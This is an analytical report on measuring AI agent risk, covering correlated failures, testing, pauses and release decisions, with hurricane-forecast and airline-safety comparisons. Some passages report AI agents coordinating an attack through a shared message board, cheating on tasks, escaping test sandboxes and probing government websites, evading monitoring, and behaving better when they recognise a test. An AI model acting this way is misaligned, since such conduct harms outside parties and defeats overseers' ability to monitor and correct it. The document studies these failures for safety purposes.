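With 1,200 agents and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,200/120.9, or about 10. Adding more agents hardly increases it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

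| Correlation between agents | Effective sample size of 1,200 agents | Ceiling on p if none of them fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78% |

The last column is a rough guide, calculated by treating the effective sample size as the number of independent trials. Even slight correlation between trials makes a clean test much less reassuring.

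Correlation also makes very large attacks more likely. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack, so that 12 join on average. If they act independently, the chance that 40 or more join is less than one in a billion. If they always act together, the average is still 12, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,200 join and a 99% chance that none do.

Expected harm is the same in both cases only if each agent does as much damage alone as in a group. That was doubtful at Hugging Face, where Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that similar agents probably could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Such cooperation raises the severity of harm as well as the correlation.

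Messages from other agents can also make an agent more likely to attack. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because the attack was outside its task, then joined after another agent posted a go-ahead. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, although a few agents refused on ethical grounds. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, only 0.8–3.5% of them took part. Persuasion explains only part of this gap, because the agents that found the board were often stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat.

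For predicting the next evaluation, the attack is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Counting the 700 as separate failures among 1,200 agents would give a hazard rate of 58%, which is of little use for that prediction. AISI's runs were also linked, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. If the correlation between runs was 0.1, AISI's 122 runs gave about as much information as nine independent ones, and the margin of error on the 8.2% should be about 3.6 times as wide.

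Agents can also fail in the same way without communicating if their tests share a fault. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, Irregular. OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site had the same name as a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Testing models from several developers offers little protection against a mistake in a shared test environment.

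Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a slower way for failures to spread. A model might pass its tests because it adopts harmful goals only rarely, in situations the tests don't include. One copy working inside the company could then pass those goals to others through shared code, instructions or memory files. The post considers this quite unlikely with current models, which are not reliable or stealthy enough, but expects these limits to weaken. If they do, a developer would have to keep checking a model throughout internal use, because its behaviour might change over time.

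### Testing before internal use

Developers have usually treated public release as the deadline for safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The Hugging Face case supports him, because OpenAI's agents first used a shared service as a message board in May, during training. A final check before release would have come after the damage.

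Nobody can test a dangerous ability without running the model, and a test that is too restricted may underestimate what the model can do. AISI left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. Anthropic also sees a trade-off between realism and risk, and wants developers to discuss how much internet access tests should allow.

The number of runs needed to measure an agent's failure rate precisely limits how much live testing anyone can justify. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 failures, and on an open network each one would be a real attack. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent runs without a failure, and a model exactly at that rate would be expected to attack outsiders three times in that many runs. Precise measurement therefore has to be done where a failure does no harm.

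Experts disagree about whether test environments can be made secure. Security experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blame preventable weaknesses in the environments. That explanation fits Anthropic's incidents, where the connection was open, and AISI's, where better network controls and live monitoring would have helped. It fits OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI had tested its environment and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder.

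A developer can still increase exposure gradually, starting with a few closely watched runs. If Mythos 5's true rate in AISI's test was 21% and the runs were independent, the first 20 runs had a 99% chance of revealing the problem. A small trial would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's failures, which affected about one run in 23,500. Checking the network connection before the test would have been far more effective for those failures than adding more trial runs.

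Outside testers are starting to get access earlier. In October, Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to its own risk assessment team's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to black out certain kinds of confidential information.

### What the pauses achieved

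All three organisations responded by reducing exposure. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports a temporary halt in training. AISI ended its runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began.

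OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the company announced another pause in training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Training resumed on 1 October.

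A pause stops the activity it covers from doing further harm, but if the developer later does all the postponed work at the same hazard rate, the harm is only delayed. Even if the work is never done, a two-week pause avoids only 4% of a year's exposure. Halving the hazard rate for the whole year would prevent about 13 times as much harm. The value of a short pause therefore depends mainly on what the developer fixes before restarting.

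During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and barred internet access before training resumed. Nobody has published failure rates from before and after these changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

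As with Waymo's school bus recall, the September escape shows that the summer's repairs were incomplete, not that they failed to lower the rate.

Stopping evaluations ends the exposure from testing, but if staff keep using the model, the company learns less about the risk that remains. Stopping training does not have this drawback. OpenAI now plans for much smaller interruptions. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping one run is far less disruptive than halting all training, so OpenAI can do it often, even when many of the alarms turn out to be false.

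## Hurricane forecasts and airline safety: two long records

AI developers have at most a few years of failure records. American weather forecasters and airlines have kept theirs for decades, and exposure in both fields grew enormously over that time. Hurricane damage rose even though forecasts became far more accurate. Airline deaths fell, despite many times more people flying.

### Better forecasts and rising damage

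While an Atlantic storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center predicts its position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season, the center compares each prediction with what the storm did. The distance between the predicted and actual positions, called the track error, has fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades for forecasts one to three days ahead, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the average forecast for two days ahead missed by 61 miles. The shipping news site gCaptain reports that the 2024 forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time.

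Forecasts of a storm's strength have improved less. In 2025, the errors for two and a half to five days ahead were 40–50% larger than the average of the previous five years. But that year's storms were also unusually hard to predict. The center judges difficulty by running a simple statistical model, which extrapolates from the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms. It then calculates the forecasters' skill:

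skill = (error of the simple model − error of the forecast) / error of the simple model

If the forecasters' error rises from 10 to 15 knots while the simple model's rises from 15 to 28, their skill improves from 33% to 46%, even though their forecasts are less accurate. In 2025, the simple model's errors were up to 90% larger than usual, and the forecasters' skill stayed close to its record high. Similarly, an AI model's failure rate can rise even as the model improves, if people start asking it harder questions.

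*Continental U.S. Hurricane Landfall Frequency and Associated Damage* (Klotzbach, Bowen and colleagues, 2018) found that hurricane damage in the mainland United States had increased significantly since 1900, even after adjusting for inflation, but found no significant trend in how many hurricanes came ashore or how strong they were.

Exposure to hurricanes has grown. About 100,000 people lived in Miami-Dade County when a hurricane devastated Miami in 1926, and about 2.7 million lived there in 2017, according to Weinkle et al. (2018). Successive studies in the same series estimated that a repeat of that storm would cost $75 billion in 1995, $157 billion in 2005 and $236 billion in 2017. Inflation explains part of the increase, and growth in the population and property in the storm's path explains most of the rest.

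Deaths have followed a different course. The hurricane that hit Galveston, Texas, in 1900 killed at least 8,000 people. Katrina killed almost 1,400 in 2005 and Helene about 250 in 2024, by the National Hurricane Center's counts. Three storms are too few to establish a trend, and the failure of New Orleans's flood defences contributed heavily to Katrina's toll. Still, a good forecast can do much more to prevent deaths than property damage, because it gives people time to leave before a storm arrives.

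### Damage at the same exposure

To compare storms from different years, researchers estimate what each would cost if it struck today's coast. They call this normalisation. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Hurricane Alicia, which did $3 billion of damage in Texas in 1983.

| Change from 1983 to 2022 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Prices | 2.48 |
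| Real wealth per person in the United States | 2.07 |
| Population of the two counties that took the strongest winds | 1.87 |

Multiplying $3 billion by all three factors gives $28.8 billion. The first factor only adjusts for inflation. The other two together measure growth in exposure, which increased 3.9-fold in 39 years, or about 3.5% a year. Muller and colleagues also use a version that counts houses instead of people, and it gives almost the same answer for Alicia.

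If normalisation works, it removes growth in exposure from the damage record. What remains depends on how often storms strike, how strong they are and how easily they damage buildings. Weinkle and colleagues normalised the damage from 197 hurricanes between 1900 and 2017 and found a total of about $2 trillion, or $17 billion a year, with no significant trend. They note that the storms themselves show no trend either, which is consistent with the damage record.

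Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019), in *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900−2018*, came to the opposite conclusion. They converted each storm's damage into the area that would have to be completely destroyed to cause the same loss. In an example described in EcoWatch's *Most Destructive Hurricanes Now 3x More Frequent Than They Were a Century*, one storm's damage equalled 23% of the wealth in the 10,000 square kilometres nearest where it came ashore, so its area of total destruction was 2,300 square kilometres. By this measure, according to ScienceAlert, the frequency of the most damaging storms rose by 330% per century and that of moderate ones by 140%.

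### Why the trend is in dispute

To measure exposure, Weinkle and colleagues combine the growth of whole counties with national wealth per person, while Grinsted and colleagues estimate the wealth in an area of fixed size around the landfall. The choice of area can change the result greatly. Weinkle and colleagues put the normalised cost of the 1900 Galveston hurricane at about $139 billion. Muller and colleagues counted only the two counties within reach of its strongest winds and got $53–58 billion, despite using the higher prices of 2022. A lower estimate for such a large storm at the start of the record makes any later rise look steeper.

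The damage figures used in the calculation are also disputed. Roger Pielke, one of Weinkle's co-authors, says that Grinsted and colleagues used a flawed dataset from the internet that combined two incompatible sources. He quotes a reviewer of his criticism as replying that Grinsted's team had checked its result against two other datasets. Pielke answers that these were the same two sources that had been combined. He has a stake in the argument, since his own group produced one of them. *Reply to Pielke (2025)*, from researchers who used the disputed dataset in a separate study, defends both the dataset and the government's damage estimates.

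Damage estimates depend heavily on the source. For Katrina, Muller and colleagues start from a government estimate of $125 billion, while Weinkle and colleagues start from $82 billion. Official figures since 1980 probably include more of the flood damage than older ones do. If the records of early storms captured only two-thirds of the losses and recent records captured all of them, a century with no real trend would appear to show a 50% rise. OpenAI froze its graders to avoid this kind of error, but nobody can remeasure the damage of 1926 by today's rules. Muller and colleagues therefore decline to draw trend lines.

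Forecasts could have helped even if the trend were flat. Normalisation usually treats buildings as equally easy to damage in every period, so stronger building codes and better preparation should push the normalised figures down. Weinkle and colleagues see no such fall, and conclude that any biases in their figures probably cancel out. But a moderate benefit would be hard to see in this record, because one very damaging storm could hide years of savings from better forecasts. The 1926 Miami hurricane alone accounts for about 12% of all normalised damage since 1900.

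### What better forecasts saved

The right comparison is between the damage a storm did and the damage it would have done to the same places with a worse forecast. Molina and Rudik (2024) came close to making this comparison in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*. They reconstructed the official forecasts, county by county, for all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States from 2005 to 2022, and compared them with the actual winds.

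They first checked that people acted on the forecasts. Counties forecast to get winds above 30 metres per second (67 mph) received about $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties forecast to get almost no wind. This money pays for measures such as evacuations, temporary flood barriers and generators.

Then they compared counties that had similar winds and rain but received forecasts of different accuracy. They also adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for differences between states in the same hurricane. Damage per county was over $220 million higher where the forecast wind speed was 8–10 metres per second too low than where it was about right. Since the actual winds were similar, damage was presumably higher because the low forecasts left people less prepared.

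To value a general improvement, Molina and Rudik assume that the cost of an error grows with its square. If an error of e costs βe², and the errors average zero with standard deviation σ, the expected cost is βσ². A small reduction in σ then saves money at the rate

2σβ

In counties with hurricane-force winds, they estimate β at $5.49 million, with a standard error of $1.73 million. The average σ is 1.4 metres per second, so reducing it by 0.1 metres per second saves about $1.5 million per county in each hurricane. They find no benefit in counties with weaker winds.

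The estimate is meant to include the cost of preparation, although nobody recorded what households spent on plywood and petrol. The argument is that sensible people prepare until another dollar spent would save just one dollar of damage. At that point, a slight change in preparation costs as much as it saves, so it can be left out of the calculation. This doesn't hold if people habitually prepare too little or too much.

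Wind forecasts improved by 0.4% a year until 2007, when the government began a programme to speed up progress, and by 3% a year after that. By 2022, errors were about a third smaller than they would have been at the old pace. Molina and Rudik calculate that the faster improvement reduced the total cost of the 26 later hurricanes by 19%, an average of $2 billion per hurricane. The programme spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, an eighth of the average saving from one hurricane. Some of the improvement might have happened without it, since computers and satellites were also getting better.

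The $2 billion estimate is much less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for β runs from about $2.1 million to $8.9 million, and if the saving varies in proportion, it lies between $0.8 billion and $3.2 billion. The estimate also depends on which storms are included. In a December 2023 draft, Molina and Rudik reported the same 19% but a saving of $5 billion per hurricane. That draft covered only the 18 strongest or costliest of 29 storms, according to NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*.

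The researchers had no data on storm surge, the seawater that wind drives ashore. A hurricane that strengthens unexpectedly might bring more surge than others with the same wind over land. If so, surge caused some of the damage they attribute to a bad forecast. On the other hand, their estimate leaves out any benefit from better forecasts of rain and surge.

Exposure has to grow by a factor of only 1.23 to cancel a 19% saving. In the Texas counties that Alicia hit, it grew by 3.5% a year, which would cancel the saving in about six years. Total damage could therefore keep rising while forecasts saved billions of dollars, and it would have risen faster without them.

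Exaggerating forecasts is not a reliable way to reduce damage. Molina and Rudik found that counties with forecasts that were too high had slightly less damage, but those counties may have spent money on protection they didn't need. About 18% of the federal protection money went to places where the wind turned out to be below 20 metres per second. People who have fled several storms that never came may also ignore the next warning.

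### The weekly crash that never came

Airlines faced a simpler version of the problem of growing exposure. In 1996, two crashes in the United States, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, killed 340 people. President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. Its February 1997 report cited a Boeing projection that growth in air traffic would lead to an airliner crash almost every week by 2015 unless the world's accident rate fell.

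The commission called for the US fatal accident rate to fall by a factor of five, or 80%, within ten years. A reduction of that size would offset a fivefold growth in flights. Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue the target. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, says the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

*Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) gives worldwide figures for the chance that a passenger who boards a scheduled flight will die in an accident or attack.

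| Period | Deaths per boarding | Fall from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 42% |

The number of passengers carried by the world's airlines grew more than 14-fold, from roughly 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. The risk per boarding fell 39-fold over about the same period, so expected deaths fell from about 900 a year to 330. Boeing's arithmetic was correct, but the accident rate did not stay constant. At the 1988–97 risk, 2019's traffic would have led to about 3,500 deaths a year.

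The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths on board in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Two crashes in 2025, of an Air India flight at Ahmedabad and an American Eagle flight at Washington, together killed 305 people on board. Airline deaths are now so rare that one crash can account for most of a year's total, which makes a single year's total weak evidence of whether the underlying risk has changed.

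US passenger airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major crash before the one at Washington. The previous one, near Buffalo in February 2009, killed 50 people shortly after the ten-year target was declared met. Between the two crashes, US airlines carried more than ten billion passengers, two of whom died in accidents.

### From near misses to changes in the cockpit

Airlines learned to use warnings that came before a crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

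The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from each report, and pilots who report an unintentional mistake promptly can usually avoid a penalty. Like counts of AI incidents, the reports don't give a hazard rate, because nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report. But a single report can reveal a confusing chart or instruction that could cause a crash.

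Airlines also check flight data from ordinary trips for events such as landings that begin too fast or too high. The FAA and the industry have pooled such data since 2007. These events are far more common than crashes, so analysts can see whether they are becoming rarer without waiting for crashes.

Some changes can be linked to a particular kind of accident. For decades, crews flew working aircraft into mountains or the ground because they didn't know where they were. The FAA required airliners to carry an improved warning system with a built-in terrain map by March 2005. US passenger airlines have not had a major crash of that kind since.

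It is harder to say how much of the total fall came from these programmes. Aircraft, engines, training and air traffic control improved too, and there was no comparison group of airlines that went without the reports and data. The risk had also been roughly halving every decade since the 1970s. The 52% fall in the decade after 1988–97 roughly matches that trend, so it gives little reason to credit the FAA's safety team. The 66% fall in 2008–17 was faster than the old trend, which is consistent with a benefit from the new programmes but doesn't prove it. These are world figures, and the American programmes were only one influence on them.

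Before the Washington collision of January 2025, the data showed a danger that nobody acted on. An army helicopter and an American Eagle jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found 15,214 cases there between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the records but closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

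### Who could act, and how fast

Cangialosi and colleagues explain that the center issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds are due. Officials can use that time to move people out of the storm's path, which cuts human exposure almost to zero, but they can do little about the amount of property there. Only decisions over decades about where and how to build can change that. Forecasters don't make those decisions, and the number of people and buildings on the coast kept growing.

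In aviation, the people with the data can usually act on it themselves. An airline can retrain its pilots within weeks, and a regulator can order a repair to every aircraft of one type. Neither tried to limit the growth of air travel, so the improvement had to come from a lower accident rate. But the FAA can ground a dangerous aircraft, and it has to decide when the risk is high enough to do so.

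The FAA waited too long to ground Boeing's 737 MAX. In December 2018, after a first crash in Indonesia in October, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft's faulty flight-control software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't corrected. The FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the fleet, for 20 months, only after a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA's estimate had combined the hazard rate with future exposure, as a forecast of harm should, but the agency took more than three months to remove that exposure by grounding the fleet.

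AI developers are more like airlines than hurricane forecasters because they can change or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers. But their evidence goes out of date sooner than evidence in either of those fields. A criminal can change tactics after a model refuses a request, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a hurricane doesn't change course because of a forecast. Forecasters also learn within five days how wrong they were, while some of a chatbot's failures are never discovered.

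Aircraft designs change slowly. An airline can fly the same type for 30 years, so engineers can usually apply what they learn from a fault in one aircraft to thousands of others, and a repair stays useful for decades. OpenAI, by contrast, moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months. If an AI developer took as long as the aviation industry to collect safety evidence, its model would be out of use before the evidence was ready.

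## How release decisions turn better tests into less harm, or more

After testing a new model, a developer decides whether to release it and to whom, which determines how many people are exposed to its risks. A test can therefore reduce harm if the developer withholds a hazardous model because of the results, or increase harm if the results lead people to believe a hazardous model is safe.

### Hazardous systems that pass

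Suppose that a fraction π of new systems is hazardous, that a test catches a fraction c of those, and that developers release every system that passes. A hazardous system that gets through is a false pass. If safe systems never fail, the expected harm per system built is

H = π(1 − c) × N × p × h

Here N is the use of each released system, and p applies only to hazardous ones.

If 100 out of 1,000 new systems are hazardous, a test that catches 80% of them lets 20 through, and one that catches 90% lets 10 through. The better test halves the number of hazardous systems that pass, although its catch rate is only ten percentage points higher.

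| Catch rate | Use per system | False passes | Expected harm (80% test, original use = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 80% | 3 | 20 | 300 |
| 90% | 3 | 10 | 150 |

If use triples while a better test halves the harm per use, total harm rises to 1.5 times its old level. With the old test, it would have tripled.

Harm also rises if a larger share of new systems is hazardous, as may happen when models become more capable. If 100 in 1,000 systems are hazardous, about 2% of those released after the 80% test are hazardous. If 500 in 1,000 are hazardous, 9% of those released are hazardous even with the 90% test.

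Tests also stop safe systems. A developer can often catch more hazardous systems by making the pass mark stricter, but then more safe ones fail too. Suppose a developer tests 100 hazardous systems and 900 safe ones, and a stricter mark raises the catch rate from 80% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%. It stops ten more hazardous systems and 90 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if the average harm from a hazardous system is more than nine times the average benefit from a safe one. Growth in use doesn't affect this comparison if harm and benefit both grow in proportion to it.

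A developer can also undo much of a test's value by repeating it. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they warn that a failed test creates strong pressure to find quick and incomplete fixes. Suppose each fix leaves the hazard in place, and the test misses it 10% of the time, independently on each attempt. The system then has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five attempts, which lowers the chance of catching the hazard from 90% to 59%.

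### When a good result brings more users

A lower failure rate may attract customers, persuade regulators or encourage the developer to offer the model more widely. Economists describe such responses by an elasticity, ε. If a 1% fall in the measured hazard rate raises use by about ε%, then N is proportional to p^(−ε), and expected harm is proportional to

p × p^(−ε) = p^(1 − ε)

The table shows what happens when the hazard rate halves.

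| Elasticity ε | Change in use | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | falls by 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | falls by 29% |
| 1 | 2 times | none |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | rises by 41% |

Harm falls when ε is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ε for AI. In *AI Safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that seemingly safe AI will attract more funding, but they give no data. Anthropic's share price was up 8% when the company announced a delay for safety reasons in November 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, but it had only just gone public, and new shares move for many reasons.

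Three cases from earlier sections give a rough idea of the possible range of ε. If a fall in risk had caused all the growth in use, ε would be the logarithm of that growth divided by the logarithm of the break-even growth, which is about 0.4 for ChatGPT's replies about suicide, 0.7 for airline travel and 1.4 for Waymo. Much of the growth had other causes, so the true values are probably lower. A developer could measure ε by giving a new safety result to some business customers a few months before the others and comparing the two groups' use of the model.

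An elasticity above 1 isn't always bad, because the extra use may replace something more dangerous, such as when a Waymo ride replaces a ride with a human driver.

The calculation assumes that the measured rate and the true rate fall together. When a model recognises a test and behaves better in it, the measured rate falls further than the true rate. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 87% less often than its predecessor when the instructions mentioned a benchmark, but only 40% less often when they didn't. If the true reduction were 40% but users responded to the 87% with an elasticity (ε) of 0.5, use would grow 2.8-fold and total cheating would rise by about two-thirds, so harm can rise even when ε is well below 1.

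### Harm before anyone acts

When a test misses a hazard, harm continues until someone detects the problem and acts. If exposure starts at N₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, the harm done during a lag L is

p × h × N₀ × (e^(gL) − 1)/g

The table gives the last part of this formula, (e^(gL) − 1)/g, in weeks of use at the starting level.

| Lag | No growth | Growth of 1.5 times a year, as for ChatGPT | Doubling every five weeks, as for OpenAI's API in 2024 |
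|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 5 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| 13 weeks | 13 | 13.7 | 36.5 |
| 26 weeks | 26 | 28.8 | 258 |

Growth at ChatGPT's rate adds little to the harm done in a few months, whereas at the API's rate, doubling the lag from 13 to 26 weeks multiplies the harm by seven. Growth that fast can't last, but it is most likely just after a release, when the developer knows least about how the model fails in public use. Limiting access at first lowers N₀, which reduces the harm proportionally, whatever the lag.

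The lag includes the time it takes to respond. When an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Faster detection could have cut the total delay by at most a tenth.

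Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how a shortage of money can delay the detection of a dangerous ability. He measured a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to complete it. In data from METR, the length of task that models could complete in half of their attempts doubled about every seven months, and a task twice as long typically cost twice as much to run. Bova defined a thorough evaluation as one covering the full range of tasks from those the model would solve 90% of the time to those it would solve 10% of the time.

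He assumed that evaluators who can't afford the full set drop the hardest tasks first. Since doubling a task's length doubles its cost, half the budget pays for tasks up to roughly half the original maximum length. The dropped tasks are the most important ones for a safety test if the most dangerous abilities are also the hardest for models to achieve, as *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) assumes.

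The consequences of dropping tasks from a test depend on how the evaluators score it. Suppose they award points for each task solved, with more points for harder tasks, and flag a model as dangerous if it scores at least 50 out of 100. A model that has just become dangerous scores 42 of the 60 points for easier tasks and 8 of the 40 for harder ones. If the evaluators drop the harder tasks but keep the threshold at 50, this model scores only 42, and they won't flag a model until a more capable one is tested. If they drop tasks worth more than 50 points, no model can reach the threshold.

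In Bova's simulations, a score of this kind led to substantial lags when the budget was reduced, and often to no alarm by 2030. His alternative was to fit a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, then estimate the length at which the model would succeed half the time. With the alarm set at about two weeks of human work, this method showed no lag even after large budget cuts.

The comparison favours the curve, because Bova generated the simulated results from a curve of the same shape. He also held its slope constant, although the slopes in METR's data varied a good deal. With a real model, the estimate could be wrong if success fell unexpectedly on tasks longer than any in the test. But his lag figures exclude simulations in which the alarm never sounded, so they understate how badly the points score performed.

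Because quick tests no longer showed clearly whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. But Anthropic says the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

### Why it matters who bears the harm

Someone who gets all the benefits of a decision and bears all its harm can't expect to lose from free information. They can ignore a test result and do what they would have done anyway, so they only need to change their decision when the evidence makes another choice look better. They may still be unlucky in a particular case.

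Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being hazardous. A safe system earns $100 million if released, while a hazardous one earns nothing and does $2 billion of damage. The test never fails a safe system. A developer who releases every system that passes can expect to earn $90 million, and the table compares this with the expected harm.

| Catch rate | Expected harm if released | Earnings minus harm | Developer who bears all the harm | Developer who bears half |
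|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $200 million | −$110 million | Holds back | Holds back |
| 30% | $140 million | −$50 million | Holds back | Releases |
| 80% | $40 million | $50 million | Releases | Releases |
| 90% | $20 million | $70 million | Releases | Releases |

A developer who bears all the harm ignores the 30% test, because the risk is still too high after a pass. With the 80% test, this developer releases after a pass, which raises expected harm from zero to $40 million but increases earnings by more than that.

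A developer who bears only half the harm will release a system that has passed only the weak test, because it expects to earn $90 million and pay for $70 million of damage. Other people pay for the remaining $70 million, so everyone together is $50 million worse off than with no test. A better test would fix this.

Tests are most useful when the developer would otherwise release the system. A developer who bears a tenth of the harm would release it untested, with $200 million of expected harm. The 80% test would reduce this to $40 million, because even a tenth of $2 billion is enough to stop the developer from releasing a system that fails the test.

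These results assume that developers know how good their tests are. A developer who bears all the harm but believes that its test catches 80%, when it actually catches 30%, will release the system and lose $50 million on average.

### When rivals don't stop

A developer who withholds a hazardous model may send its customers to a worse one. Suppose the withheld model has hazard rate p₁, and a fraction r of its use would move to a rival with hazard rate p₂. If failures are equally severe, withholding the model changes expected harm by

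N × h × (r × p₂ − p₁)

Withholding the safer of two models raises harm by 20% if 80% of its use would move to the other model, which fails 1.5 times as often. If only half would move, harm falls by 25%. The calculation is like the one for Waymo's passengers, except that the alternative is another AI system instead of a human driver.

But any developer can make this argument, and each has a reason to think its own model is safer. If they all release, total harm may be higher than if they had all waited. No developer gains by waiting alone, but all could gain from an agreement to wait if each could check that the others were complying.

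Evaluation is most valuable in release decisions because a test result that outsiders can verify, unlike a company's private worry, gives companies and governments a shared reason to act. Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical about evaluation in general, but they think results can help coordinate decisions on safety requirements or limits on development. They recommend that developers commit in advance to halt if a model reaches a specified level of ability, and to resume only once they can make a stronger case that it is safe.

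### What a pass does not prove

Barnett and Thiergart's main objection is that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a computer during a test might have succeeded with better tools, more training or a different prompt.

GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Google researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who had taken the 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated the danger of releasing it.

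They say a test for misuse can still work if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. For example, evaluators can use versions without safety training, but they lose this advantage if anyone can download the model. They think risks from a model acting on its own are much harder to rule out, because the model might use abilities that evaluators missed or deliberately do badly on the test.

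They also doubt that evaluators will get a warning in time. Developers often look for a weaker version of a dangerous ability, expecting it to appear first. But both versions might appear together, or the stronger one might appear between scheduled tests.

In the false-pass model, these are all reasons why nobody knows the catch rate c. Developers can make a sensible decision without proof that a model is harmless, but they need some idea of how much a pass should reassure them. One useful check is whether a model keeps improving as evaluators spend more on the test, as models did in AISI's tests of attacks on a simulated company.

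Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should set far more cautious limits than they would if tests were reliable, give outside auditors the same access as their own staff, and not treat evaluation as the main protection. More cautious limits would cause more false alarms. By the earlier arithmetic, these are worth accepting when a hazardous system could do many times more harm than a safe one does good. That is plausible for the catastrophes Barnett and Thiergart have in mind, but not for most everyday failures.

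### The "climb to Armageddon"

Cappelen and colleagues go further and argue that safety measures can make a catastrophe worse. They ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for chalk when she is four feet up, giving it to her will only help her fall from higher. AI is similar, they argue, if four premises hold:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
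2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

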